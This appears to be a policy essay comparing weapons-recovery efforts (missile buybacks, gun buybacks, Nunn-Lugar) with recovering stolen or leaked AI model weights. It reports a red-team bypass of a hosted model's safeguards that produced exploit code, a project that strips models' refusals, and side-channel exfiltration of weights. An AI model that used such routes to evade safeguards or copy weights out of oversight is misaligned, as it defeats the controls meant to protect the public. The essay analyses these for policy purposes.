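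The 43 missiles in Algeria are about 0.3% of the 15,000 that were missing on the official figures. In 2004, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 1% of the world's 500,000 to 750,000 missiles were outside government control, according to the Small Arms Survey's *Missing Missiles*. That is 5,000 to 7,500 missiles. If even half of Libya's missing missiles were real and in private hands, they would have roughly doubled that number.

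### The weapons left in Afghanistan in 2021

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the United States could not realistically collect the weapons it had bought for the Afghan forces. A Pentagon report cited in *Calculable Losses* (Schroeder, 2024) estimated that nearly three-quarters of 427,015 small arms and light weapons were still in the country in March 2022. The Pentagon labelled one of its main sources "LOW CONFIDENCE" and thought the true stock was lower. American auditors had earlier found missing or duplicate information for 203,888 of 474,823 serial numbers (43%) in one of the Pentagon's two databases.

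Better records would have helped investigators trace the rifles that later crossed a border, though they would not have brought the rifles back. They could also have made some precautions unnecessary. Washington Monthly's *New Kabul Scare* (2021) reported that nobody seemed to know how many MANPADS were in Afghanistan, and that experts dismissed a RAND figure of 4,500 as unreliable. During the evacuation, military planes made corkscrew landings and other aircraft dropped flares in case somebody had a working one.

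The Americans had also struggled to find lost equipment while they still controlled their bases. The army listed 174,247 items as unaccounted for in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2010. By May 2014 it had recovered 23% of them, according to a Pentagon inspector's report described by the Federation of American Scientists. The recovered items made up 44% of the missing value, so the army was better at recovering expensive equipment. It may have searched harder for that equipment, or expensive items may be easier to find.

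### Why did the Somali operation succeed?

In 1998 Eritrea gave a few dozen shoulder-fired missiles to Hussein Aideed, a Somali warlord. Five years later American operatives bought 41 of them, reportedly for $500,000 in cash, or about $12,000 each. Aideed said he had received only 41, while other sources told UN investigators the number was 43 to 45. The Americans recovered at least 91% of the missiles by any of these counts.

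Schroeder attributes this to two circumstances. The man who had received the missiles still had most of them, and he no longer needed them because he had made a truce with Ethiopia in 1999. The table also includes Schroeder's figures for Iraq, where looters emptied many government depots after the 2003 invasion and American troops then offered $500 for each missile.

| Search | Missiles at issue | Recovered | Who had them |
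|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, from 1990 | About 1,000 supplied, several hundred of them unfired | Perhaps 50 or 100 | Many rival commanders |
| Libya, from 2011 | Up to 20,000 | About 5,000, including components | Unguarded depots, militias and looters |
| Iraq, from 2003 | About 5,000 in government depots | At least 300 | Looters, insurgents and people they sold to |
| Somalia, 2003 | 41 to 45 | 41 | Mostly one warlord |

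Four cases can't show exactly how much each circumstance matters, especially as the favourable ones tend to occur together, but the number of holders looks like the most important. In Libya the searchers had money, early access and a friendly interim government, but they seem to have stalled once the missiles had passed from the depots to many different holders. Speed mattered because it let the searchers reach some depots before the looters had finished. In Afghanistan the CIA started about four years after the first deliveries, when there was no depot left to secure.

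Recovering missiles probably requires access to the territory, but access isn't enough. The Taliban's victory ended any chance of collecting weapons on the ground, however good the lists were. An inventory helps recovery less than one might expect, but without one, searchers can't tell how much progress they have made or when to stop. Eritrea's delivery to Aideed was small enough for investigators to argue over two to four missiles, whereas estimates for Afghanistan and Libya differ by hundreds or thousands.

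Even the Somali recovery may have come too late. UN investigators thought the two SA-7s fired at the Israeli airliner in Mombasa may have been missiles that Aideed sold on the black market in Mogadishu before the Americans made their offer.

### What is partial recovery worth?

Recovering only some of the missiles still helps, because each one can be fired only once. If every loose missile has the same small chance of being used against an airliner, recovering a quarter of them cuts the expected number of attacks by a quarter.

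The real benefit may be smaller. A terrorist group needs only one or two missiles, and if it can easily buy them from the remaining stock, removing a quarter won't stop it. A buyback also tends to collect missiles from willing sellers, who may not be the people most likely to shoot at an airliner. Still, destroying the recovered missiles does shrink the supply. On the rough figures above, the mujahideen used up about 360 Stingers by firing them, several times as many as the CIA bought back.

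Running a model doesn't use up its weights, so the number of copies doesn't fall with use as a stock of missiles does. Recovering some of the copies also achieves much less than recovering the same share of missiles. Seizing 41 of 43 missiles would remove 95% of the possible shots. But if 43 people each had a copy of a stolen model and the authorities seized 41, the two remaining holders could still do everything they could do before, and either could resupply the other 41 people within a day. The authorities would need to seize all 43 copies. If they had a 95% chance of success with each holder, independently of the others, their chance of getting every copy would be 0.95⁴³, or about 11%.

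Stolen missiles can be copied too, but this requires a weapons industry, so a guerrilla commander with one Stinger could not make a second. Pakistan reportedly turned Stingers over to China (Los Angeles Times, 1992), and Schroeder lists an illegal North Korean copy of the missile.

Recovering some copies of a model's weights has some value while only a few holders have them and aren't sharing them. In the earlier illustration, ten holders had a 60% chance of keeping the model among themselves for a month. If the authorities seize the copies held by five of them, the chance rises to 77%. That gives defenders some extra time, and it may disarm a particularly dangerous holder whom the others won't resupply. Once the weights are on a public website, seizing copies one at a time has almost no effect, since anyone who loses a copy can download another.

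The Libyan argument about gripstocks suggests counting gripstocks instead of missiles. A holder with twenty missiles and one gripstock has one reloadable weapon, so taking the gripstock may be more useful than taking a missile. For a large model, the nearest equivalent of a gripstock is the computing hardware that runs the model. Unlike copies of the file, chips are physical objects that investigators can count, and a holder who loses them has to find more.

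### When a stolen file is like Aideed's missiles

The comparison with Somalia holds best when there is one known holder who has not yet copied the weights. An employee with a single drive, or a hacker whose only copy is on one rented server, is in much the same position as Aideed with his crates. Seizing that one copy removes the whole capability. But Aideed's missiles stayed mostly in one place for five years, whereas a thief can copy the weights in minutes or hours.

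It is also harder to confirm that no copies of a stolen AI model are left than to confirm that no missiles are. Investigators in Somalia could compare the 41 missiles they had with the number that Eritrea had supposedly sent, but a developer can't tell from a registry of its own copies how many the thief has made.

Traffic records can help show whether anyone copied a stolen model from a rented server. Cloud companies generally meter outgoing traffic to bill for it, and a complete copy of a terabyte-sized model can't leave over the network without adding to that total. A thief can shrink the file by storing its numbers less precisely, so investigators should look for a total far below a terabyte, ideally no more than a few gigabytes. If the server sent out that little between the theft and the seizure, and the company can show that nobody copied or removed its disks, the seizure probably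 recovered everything. An employee's drive is harder to check, because the employee could have plugged it into any computer, and investigators can't read the logs of a computer they never find.

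## Can holders be paid to give it up?

Payments recovered nearly all of Aideed's missiles but only a small share of the CIA's Stingers. Two deals are too few to show when paying holders works, but governments have also bought back hundreds of thousands of guns, and researchers have measured how deaths and crime changed afterwards. The results depend heavily on whether the law let owners keep or replace their guns.

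### Australia's compulsory buyback

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles and self-loading and pump-action shotguns. Owners had to give them up, and the government paid them based on each model's retail price. According to *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (Leigh and Neill, 2010), the authorities collected 659,690 guns. That was about a fifth of the country's total. Surveys suggest that the share of households with a gun fell from 15% in 1992 to 8% in 2000.

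Many owners ignored the law. Estimates of compliance range from 90% in Tasmania to about 50% in Queensland and New South Wales. These estimates are imprecise because most states had not required owners to register rifles and shotguns, so nobody knew how many there were.

Leigh and Neill tested whether gun deaths fell more in the Australian states and territories that gave up more guns. Tasmania handed in 7,302 guns per 100,000 residents, while the Australian Capital Territory, around Canberra, handed in 1,698. They estimate that removing 3,500 guns per 100,000 people, roughly the national figure, cut gun suicides by 1.9 per 100,000 a year, or 74%. The 95% confidence interval is wide because there were only eight states and territories to compare. It runs from 0.8 to 2.9 fewer deaths, and the upper end exceeds the rate before the buyback, which was 2.55. When they used annual data from 1968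 to 2006, the estimated fall ranged from 45% to 78%. For gun homicides, the simple comparison gives a fall of 36%, but the interval runs from no gun homicides to more than twice as many as before.

These estimates may include the effect of the new licensing and storage rules as well as the buyback, because states with many guns tended to have lax gun laws and so saw their rules change more. The simple comparison also can't rule out that people who would have shot themselves used another method, although Leigh and Neill think the annual data make complete substitution improbable.

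Other researchers reach different answers, largely because they make different comparisons. Ramchand and Saunders point out in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia* that gun deaths were already falling before 1996, so any estimate of the reforms' effect depends on what would have happened without them. Chapman, Alpers and colleagues (2006), in *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms*, projected the earlier national trend forward and found that gun deaths fell at least twice as fast after the reforms. A later study covering twenty years found that gun deaths fell by 3% a year before the reforms and 5% a year after, according to Macquarie University's *Australia 20 years after gun reform no mass shootings, declining firearm deaths*, though the change for homicides was not statistically significant. Lee and Suardi (2008), in *Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect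 on Gun Deaths*, looked for a sudden break in the long-run figures and found little sign of one.

Two studies with comparison groups contradict Leigh and Neill on suicide. *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (Gilmour et al., 2018) found no additional effect on gun suicides among women, and among men the trend worsened. According to the review *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, another study compared Australia with a weighted mix of countries drawn from a pool of 28 and found a significant fall in homicides but not in suicides.

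*A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"* (Langmann, 2025) concludes that most of the Australian evidence shows no benefit. But it leaves out Leigh and Neill, whose comparison between states is one of the better designs. Langmann's point about mass shootings is stronger. Australia had 13 between 1979 and 1996 and none in the following decade. In six of the 13, the killer could have used any gun, and in another five, the gun was of a type that stayed legal.

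The programme probably reduced gun suicides, though it is uncertain by how much, and its effect on homicides is unclear. It certainly removed a large share of the guns, which the voluntary American programmes have not done.

### Voluntary buybacks in American cities

American cities usually run gun buybacks as one-off, voluntary events where anyone can exchange a gun for cash or a gift card. In *Have U.S. gun buyback programs misfired?*, Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson (2025) studied the effect of these events on crime and deaths. They identified 339 buybacks between 1991 and 2015, at which cities typically paid $25 to $450 per gun. Half of the events collected 157 guns or fewer.

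The main test covers 94 gun buybacks in 43 cities and compares the change in gun crime after each one with the change in cities that held none at the time. Gun crime did not fall, and with 95% confidence the study rules out a drop of more than 1.2% in the first year. Death records show no fall in gun suicides or homicides either. Gun crime rose by about 7% in the first two months, but a statistical check better suited to a small number of cities gave a p-value of 0.153, so the rise could easily be chance.

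Charbonneau (2023), in *Gun Buyback Programs in the United States*, warns that researchers could miss a real effect because buybacks take in so small a fraction of the guns. The United States has about 12,000 guns for every 10,000 people. The median buyback collected 4 guns per 10,000 county residents, or 0.03% of that stock, and even the average of 14 is only 0.12%. If gun crime fell in proportion, a study of this kind wouldn't detect the drop. The result therefore doesn't show that removing guns is useless, but it does suggest that cities weren't collecting the guns that criminals use, since taking even a few percent of those might have produced a visible drop.

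Studies of single cities add a little evidence. Seattle bought back about 1,170 guns in 1992, but gun crime did not fall significantly. Boston collected 1,019 guns in a 2006 buyback, and shootings fell by 30% over the next four years. The city paid $200 for each handgun, asked sellers to prove that they lived in Boston, and put the drop-off points in high-crime areas. But the buyback was part of a larger campaign against violence, so its own contribution to the decline is unknown.

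### Why did Australia collect so many more?

Price doesn't explain much of the difference. Ferrazares and colleagues report that Australia spent about $230 million on some 640,000 guns. That is roughly $360 each, which is within the range American cities offered.

The ban mattered more, because an Australian who kept a prohibited rifle was breaking the law and one who sold it could not legally buy another, whereas an American seller could spend the gift card on a replacement the same week. Australia also had no domestic gun manufacturers supplying the public, and imports after the buyback averaged about 30,000 guns a year. Leigh and Neill calculate that rebuilding the stock at that rate would have taken around 20 years.

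A voluntary offer also attracts the wrong sellers, those who value their guns least. In one American study, 59% of participants were over 55. Several surveys found that more than half of participants had another gun at home, and in another, about a quarter said the gun they had sold was not in good working order. A compulsory programme reaches more owners, but those who defy it may well include the most dangerous.

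Compulsion also depends on whether a government can carry it through. Canada has banned about 2,500 types of firearm since 2020, but in June 2026 it extended an amnesty for owners while the Supreme Court considers a challenge, according to *Feds extend gun amnesty while Supreme Court case plays out* (Bronskill, 2026). By October, owners had surrendered fewer than half of the banned guns, according to *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (Blacklock's Reporter, 2026).

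### How payments backfire

Baltimore held the first American gun buyback in 1974 and paid $50 each for about 13,500 guns. When the police commissioner asked for federal money to continue, the agency responsible refused, pointing out that people could buy a cheap handgun for less than $50 and sell it to the police at a profit, which would encourage manufacturers to make more. Ferrazares and colleagues do not report that this happened in Baltimore.

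In August 2022, a man drove from West Virginia to a gun buyback in Utica, New York, with 60 auto sears he had made on a 3D printer. Auto sears are small parts that make a gun fully automatic. The buyback paid $350 for each, so he left with $21,000 in gift cards, according to AP's *Seller exploits gun buyback loophole with help of 3D printer* (2022). He said he wanted to show that buybacks are futile when people can print weapons. New York's attorney general then changed the rules. Houston stopped accepting printed guns after a seller there made $3,000, according to *Man gets $21,000 for 3D printed guns in NY*.

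Regular buybacks may also make people more willing to buy guns, since they can count on selling old ones to the city. A buyer who keeps raising the offer gives holders a reason to wait, which may have been part of the CIA's problem in Afghanistan. New South Wales could have a milder form of this problem. It began a new buyback in November 2026, after the Bondi Beach attack of December 2025, and pays up to A$1,000 per gun now and up to A$10,000 for more valuable guns from early 2027. Owners handed in 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to surrender another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Together these are about 4% of the 274,000 guns that the new restrictions may affect, on the highest estimate Xinhua reported in August. One month is too short to judge the programme, and people with expensive guns have a reason to wait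 for the higher payments.

Organisers have tried to avoid such problems. The Small Arms Survey noted in 2002 that weapons collection programmes were moving from individual payments to collective rewards, such as development projects for a whole community. Collective rewards remove the profit from bringing in extra weapons, but they require a community that can pressure its armed members.

### Paying for a file

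Suppose a hacker offers to sell a government the stolen weights of a dangerous model for $6 million. The government wants the hacker to no longer have the model, but the hacker can copy the file before handing it over. The hacker may therefore still have the model after the sale, and the government will have paid for a file that the developer could have given it for free.

Offering more money doesn't stop sellers from keeping copies. A rifle owner sells only if the price is higher than what the rifle is worth to them, so a higher offer brings in rifles that people value more. But a hacker who secretly keeps a copy gives up nothing by selling and can accept any price. The hacker has a reason to delete the last copy only if keeping it is risky, and the threat of punishment can create that risk without a payment.

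The government could pay in instalments, say $100,000 a month for as long as the model stays off the internet. This gives a lone holder a reason not to publish, because publication is easy to see. It doesn't stop the holder from using the model, and a private sale might go unnoticed. Instalments also work badly when there are several holders. If each of ten holders has the 5% monthly risk of a leak used earlier, a holder who complies fully still faces a 37% chance each month that at least one of the other nine leaks the file. That holder can expect fewer than three payments, so a quick sale looks better.

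A standing offer to buy stolen models also makes theft more profitable. If stealing a model costs a gang $2 million in effort and risk and succeeds one time in five, and a criminal buyer would pay $6 million, the expected income is $1.2 million and the theft isn't worth attempting. If a government also offers $6 million, the gang can copy the file and sell it to both buyers for a total of $12 million. That raises the expected income to $2.4 million, which is more than the theft costs. A stolen missile could be sold only once, so a matching government offer wouldn't make stealing it profitable.

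The government would also have to decide whether to pay for each copy or once per model. If it pays for each copy, holders can make more copies to sell, for less than it cost the man in Utica to print his auto sears. If it pays once per model, only the first seller gets the money, and everyone else with a copy has no reason to come forward.

A single secret purchase does less harm than a public offer, and it can be worth making to help an investigation. Investigators may be able to identify the stolen version from the file and the thief from the negotiations. But the government should then treat the money as an investigative expense and assume that the seller still has the model.

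### What money can still buy

Paying for copyable things works when the buyer can use the purchase to make every other copy less useful. Software companies do this with bug bounties, which reward people for reporting security flaws. A researcher who sells a report still knows about the flaw, but once the company has fixed it and users have installed the fix, an exploit for that flaw no longer works on their machines, whoever has a copy. The company therefore doesn't need to trust the seller. It can also test a report before paying, which protects it from buying worthless ones, and it is glad if the reward makes more people search for flaws.

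Buying an exploit protects users only if it leads to a fix, so a government that keeps the exploit secret doesn't protect them. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party for a way into a locked iPhone but did not give Apple the details needed to fix the flaw. The seller in such a deal can often sell the same method elsewhere, and every user remains exposed.

No fix disables a stolen model in this way, because its abilities don't depend on one flaw in someone else's software. Bounties can still help in limited ways. A developer can pay people to report ways around the safeguards on its hosted model and then block those methods, although this does nothing about a copy outside its control. Bounties can also fund work to find and fix the software flaws that a stolen model would exploit. A government with $6 million to spend would probably do better to buy several hundred reports of such flaws, at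 $10,000 to $20,000 each, than to buy back the model file.

Rewards for naming a thief or a buyer avoid the copying problem too, since the government is paying for information and doesn't need to be the only one who has it. The US State Department already offers up to $10 million for information on foreign-state hackers who attack critical infrastructure. A buyback gives the thief another customer, but a reward makes sharing the model more dangerous because any customer might inform. If a thief sells to ten customers and each has a 5% chance of informing, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

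The reward should go only to people who had no part in the theft, or at least not to its organisers, who could otherwise steal a model and collect the money by naming an accomplice. A reward also works only if the police can arrest the person named. Identifying a foreign intelligence officer helps diplomatic efforts, but the officer will probably stay free and the agency will keep the model. A thief who fears exposure may also publish the model to hide the fact that only one person had it.

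Payment is most promising when a developer has the only copies of a dangerous model and is thinking of publishing the weights. The government needs the developer only to keep the weights private, not to delete them, and a breach would be obvious. The developer also has assets that a court can seize. The price would have to cover whatever the developer expected to gain from publishing, such as customers for related services or a reputation that attracts engineers.

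Paying a holder to give up a dangerous capability only delays its spread. The delay ends when another company publishes an equally capable model, or immediately if somebody steals the weights. If rivals are likely to catch up within six months, the government should pay no more than six months of extra preparation is worth.

Repeated deals would also give other companies a reason to build dangerous models and ask for money not to release them, which is the incentive that worried the federal agency in 1974. The Australian programme suggests that a government could remove this incentive by banning publication and compensating only developers whose models existed before it announced the ban. This works only for developers under that government's law. A foreign company could refuse the money and publish, or take the money and wait for its own government to publish.

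## Can copied model files be recalled?

Asking websites to take a file down costs much less than paying people to give it up, and large sites usually respond to a formal demand. But Özcan and colleagues conclude that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and the best-documented attempts support this conclusion. Each time, the file was soon available elsewhere, even when its publisher withdrew it within hours.

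### Three files that stayed available

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group that campaigns for unrestricted access to guns, published the design files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable single-shot pistol. The group counted more than 100,000 downloads in two days. The US State Department then told it to remove the files while officials decided whether posting them counted as exporting arms data without a licence. The group complied about three days after publication, but other people had already uploaded the files to The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site whose operators had no reason to follow State Department instructions.

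The legal dispute over whether Defense Distributed could host the files went on for years. In 2018 the government agreed in a settlement to let the group publish again, but a federal judge blocked the plan at the request of several states. Throughout the dispute, anyone who wanted the files could get them elsewhere.

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, somebody posted a torrent link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. People who download a torrent also send pieces of the file to each other, without depending on a central server. Meta therefore had no single host it could ask to remove the files, and there is no reliable count of the downloads.

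The package contained models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, they total about 236 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second home connection can download in a little over five hours.

Users also put copies on Hugging Face and on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta had begun sending takedown requests and that Hugging Face's chief executive had cautioned users against uploading the weights. In a letter dated 20 March, more than two weeks after the leak, Meta (2023) demanded that GitHub remove llama-dl, a program for downloading the weights. Users had copied the program so many times that GitHub applied the demand to a network of 403 repositories.

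GitHub soon restored the material after the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect it, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that the site restores disputed content after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court, which Meta apparently did not do. Meta might have had difficulty claiming copyright even in the weights themselves, since copyright protects what people create and a computer works out the weights.

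In June 2023, two US senators complained to Meta that its Llama model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Meta later published more Llama models for anyone to download.

Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, a language model that its researchers in China published on 15 April 2024. They withdrew it a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" a safety test. Before publishing a model, Microsoft requires an internal board to check whether it will carry out harmful tasks, according to a report excerpted on Slashdot. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and that they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

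The company OctoAI had started offering WizardLM-2 to its customers. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* says that Microsoft withdrew the model almost as fast as OctoAI could launch it. OctoAI kept it running and did its own toxicity testing. About a year after the model was uploaded to Ollama, a library of models that people can run on their own computers, the page *WizardLM 2* still offered what its uploader called the original version.

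Nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 was dangerous, so people had little reason to respect the withdrawal. People would probably cooperate more if a developer warned that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Some would still keep their copies, and a few might want the model more because of the warning.

### Fifty thousand image models

Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, attempted a much larger removal. Many of its files were small add-ons that let an image generator reproduce a real person's appearance, and people used them to make sexual images without that person's consent. In May 2025 the site announced a ban on models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic found that Civitai then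 deleted at least 50,000 such models.

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before deleting the models, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save the files. They shared a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 there, about a tenth of the number deleted. Uploaders had given them names such as "Test model", apparently to hide what the files were for. To find a particular person's model, a user had to enter its old name, old address or hash on a separate website, which then supplied the new link.

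It was unclear whether the copies broke Hugging Face's rules. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that they violated a ban on sexual content made without consent. 404 Media points out that the rules did not explicitly forbid models of real people, and that such models produce sexual images only if someone uses them that way. Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions. Someone who wants a file removed from several sites may have to show each site that the file breaks its rules.

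Many models also went to CivArchive, which moderates content less strictly. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, counted 8,318 of them there and 10,678 on Civitai. About 79% of those on CivArchive have the same upload date, 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai introduced stricter content rules ahead of its ban on models of real people. *Monet* describes this as a rapid migration, possibly in response to the new rules. But more than 6,500 uploads in one day could also be a bulk import by whoever runs the archive, in which case one person with a script preserved most of the collection.

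*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined what people shared in a 4chan community that makes fake nude images. Of the sexual-image models they exchanged, 98.7% came through one archive site. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the models on that site at least once, yet people could still download them. The sample could not include models that had disappeared completely, so 63% is not the share of deleted models that survive. Still, deletion often failed to keep models from the people most interested in using them.

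These add-ons are easier to save than a frontier language model. They typically take up a few hundred megabytes or less, so several thousand fit in the space of one terabyte-sized model. Fewer sites would store a model that large for free, and fewer volunteers would have room for it. A torrent reduces this difficulty because the people who download the file also help distribute it, as they did with LLaMA.

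### Switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw a model much more effectively. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model, as it had used them against the Liberator files.

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a US government letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the national-security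 concern.

The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI and advised companies to consider whether they need ways to verify users' identities.

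The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Those models included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, which generally publishes the weights of its Kimi models. If Anthropic is right, the government cut off a hosted model over something people could already do with a downloaded one. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the evidence here comes from its own account.

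Anthropic objected that a narrow way around the safeguards should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that developers could release almost no new frontier models under that standard. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process for doing so.

While access was suspended, the company trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

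Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious such a bypass is. The draft scores each technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Hosted models are easy to switch off, so much of the next dispute will be about when to do it, and an agreed scale would be useful then.

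A single letter stopped a model on every service that offered it. Nobody had to find the users or persuade them to delete anything, and the developer could change the safeguards and bring the model back. But the shutdown did not retrieve what people had obtained during the model's first three days online, such as lists of software flaws or answers saved for distillation.

### Why can't a holder prove that a file is gone?

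If a developer agrees to delete a dangerous model and a rival government wants proof, inspectors can check any drive they are given. They can fill a 20-terabyte drive with 20 terabytes of random data, then read it all back. Random data can't be compressed, so a drive that returns all of it correctly has no room for a hidden model. The test can't rule out copies on drives that the developer hasn't shown them.

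There may be many such drives because, as Barnett notes, ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips and in saved checkpoints. Inspectors would have to account for all of these and any copies people made from them.

Complete records would help, but even records that nobody could alter could miss a copy. A developer might extract the weights through a side channel, by working out what a chip is processing from physical signs such as its power consumption. The computer's logs might not record this. Barnett expects such an attack to be much easier for a developer than for an outsider, because the developer has the machines. Governments have faced the same uncertainty about copies of other digital files, including the electronic warhead designs of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network.

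If a developer creates a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett recommends at least monitoring what the developer runs on its chips and watching for attempts to move the weights elsewhere. This would still be necessary if the developer promised to delete the model. Even constant monitoring could miss a copy that someone took before it began.

Deletion is also unreliable when every holder is cooperative. Suppose 100 people have a copy, and each has a 99% chance of truly deleting it, including any forgotten backups. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that no copy remains is

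0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or about 37%. On average, one copy survives. To get a 95% chance of complete deletion, each holder would have to fail no more than about once in 1,950 attempts. With 100,000 holders, the number of Liberator downloads in the first two days, a failure rate of only one in 100,000 would bring the chance back down to 37%.

Real holders influence one another. Researchers at one university may all delete a file because their employer orders it, which makes complete success more likely than the calculation suggests. Civitai's users, however, made more copies when they learned of the coming removals. Officials might not know whether a holder has deleted the file or hidden it, because the two can look exactly the same.

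### What takedowns achieve

Takedowns make files harder to find. After Civitai's ban, people could no longer find the copies on Hugging Face by searching for a celebrity's name. They had to know about the separate index, which probably puts off some casual users. 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to the people who make such images.

The number of users a takedown deters is much less certain. The studies of image models mostly measure whether files remain available, not how many people gave up looking. About a tenth of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face, but that finding covers only one site, and other copies may be in archives or on private drives. A better test would compare downloads or reports of abuse before and after a removal, with similar models that stayed online as a control group.

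Takedowns also create legal risk for identifiable people and companies. In May 2026 Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, a project that makes software for removing models' refusals. The project then deleted its modified versions of Llama from every repository it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. It could not delete copies that others had already downloaded. Pressure from payment companies may work better than copyright claims when a site depends on customer payments. Such pressure contributed to the removal of tens of thousands of models from Civitai, while Meta's letter to GitHub had only a temporary effect.

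Hosting sites could make removals more effective with little effort. The people who saved Civitai's models look up each file by its hash, and Hugging Face could use the same hashes to find exact copies under any name, at least until uploaders began altering the files.

Sites could also remove dangerous models without advance notice. Civitai's warning was considerate to uploaders, but it gave other users time to save the files. *From Celebrities to Anyone* recommends that sites concentrate on preventing publication, which would be better still, but the number of models makes this difficult. *Video Deepfake Abuse* searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms associated with abusive images and found more than 29,000 models, though the terms alone don't prove what any particular model is for. Screening would be more practical for frontier language models because there are far fewer of them.

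The value of a takedown also depends on how many people it takes to do serious harm. Suppose a removal cuts a model's users from 10,000 to 1,000. If every user does a similar amount of harm, as may be roughly true of people making fake nude images, the total falls by 90%. But suppose one user in 1,000 would use the model to attempt a mass-casualty attack. If the takedown is equally likely to deter every user, the chance of at least one attempt falls from almost 100% to 63%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the people who give up after a takedown are mostly casual users, few of whom would have attempted an attack.

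## Does helping others secure their stockpiles work?

Payments and takedowns deal with copies that are already loose, but a government can also help other holders guard what they still control. The largest programme of this kind began after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and left nuclear weapons in four new countries that were short of money to look after them. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to spend American defence money on securing and destroying a former enemy's weapons. The programme ran for more than twenty years and clearly got rid of a great many weapons, but its effect on theft is much harder to establish.

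### Destroying weapons and guarding the rest

Part of the money went towards destroying weapons. By May 2013 the programme had deactivated 7,616 of about 13,300 warheads and destroyed 926 intercontinental missiles, according to the final scorecard, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces. Deactivating a warhead means taking it off its missile or bomber, and Russia took the warheads apart itself. Russia had agreed to cut its arsenal under the START treaty, so it would have removed many of these weapons anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

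The rest of the work was closer to what an AI developer would need. Soviet nuclear sites had relied on closed cities, armed guards and fear of the secret police, and many kept their inventories on paper. That was a reasonable defence against foreign spies but a poor one against unpaid employees. American teams began with quick fixes, such as bricking up windows and fitting steel doors, and later added cameras, radiation detectors at the exits and computerised inventories. The Pentagon also paid for better security at 24 warhead storage sites and for 616 train shipments of warheads, according to the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) from DTRA, its threat-reduction agency.

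The Pentagon's share had cost more than $8 billion by 2012. Two other departments ran related programmes, and the three together asked for about $880 million for 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement. WAMC's *Russia To Go It Alone On Nuke Disarmament* (2012) reported that the Russians had resisted or threatened to pull out many times before. By then Russia could pay for its own security and disliked being treated as an aid recipient. It also objected to American access to secret sites and to terms that protected American contractors from liability for accidents. Some nuclear security work continued under a narrower agreement until the end of 2014, when Russia stopped most of it, nine months after annexing Crimea. Support had also wavered in Washington.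 Dvorkin (2015) recalls in *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program* that Republicans pressed for cuts during George W. Bush's first term.

### Taking the uranium away

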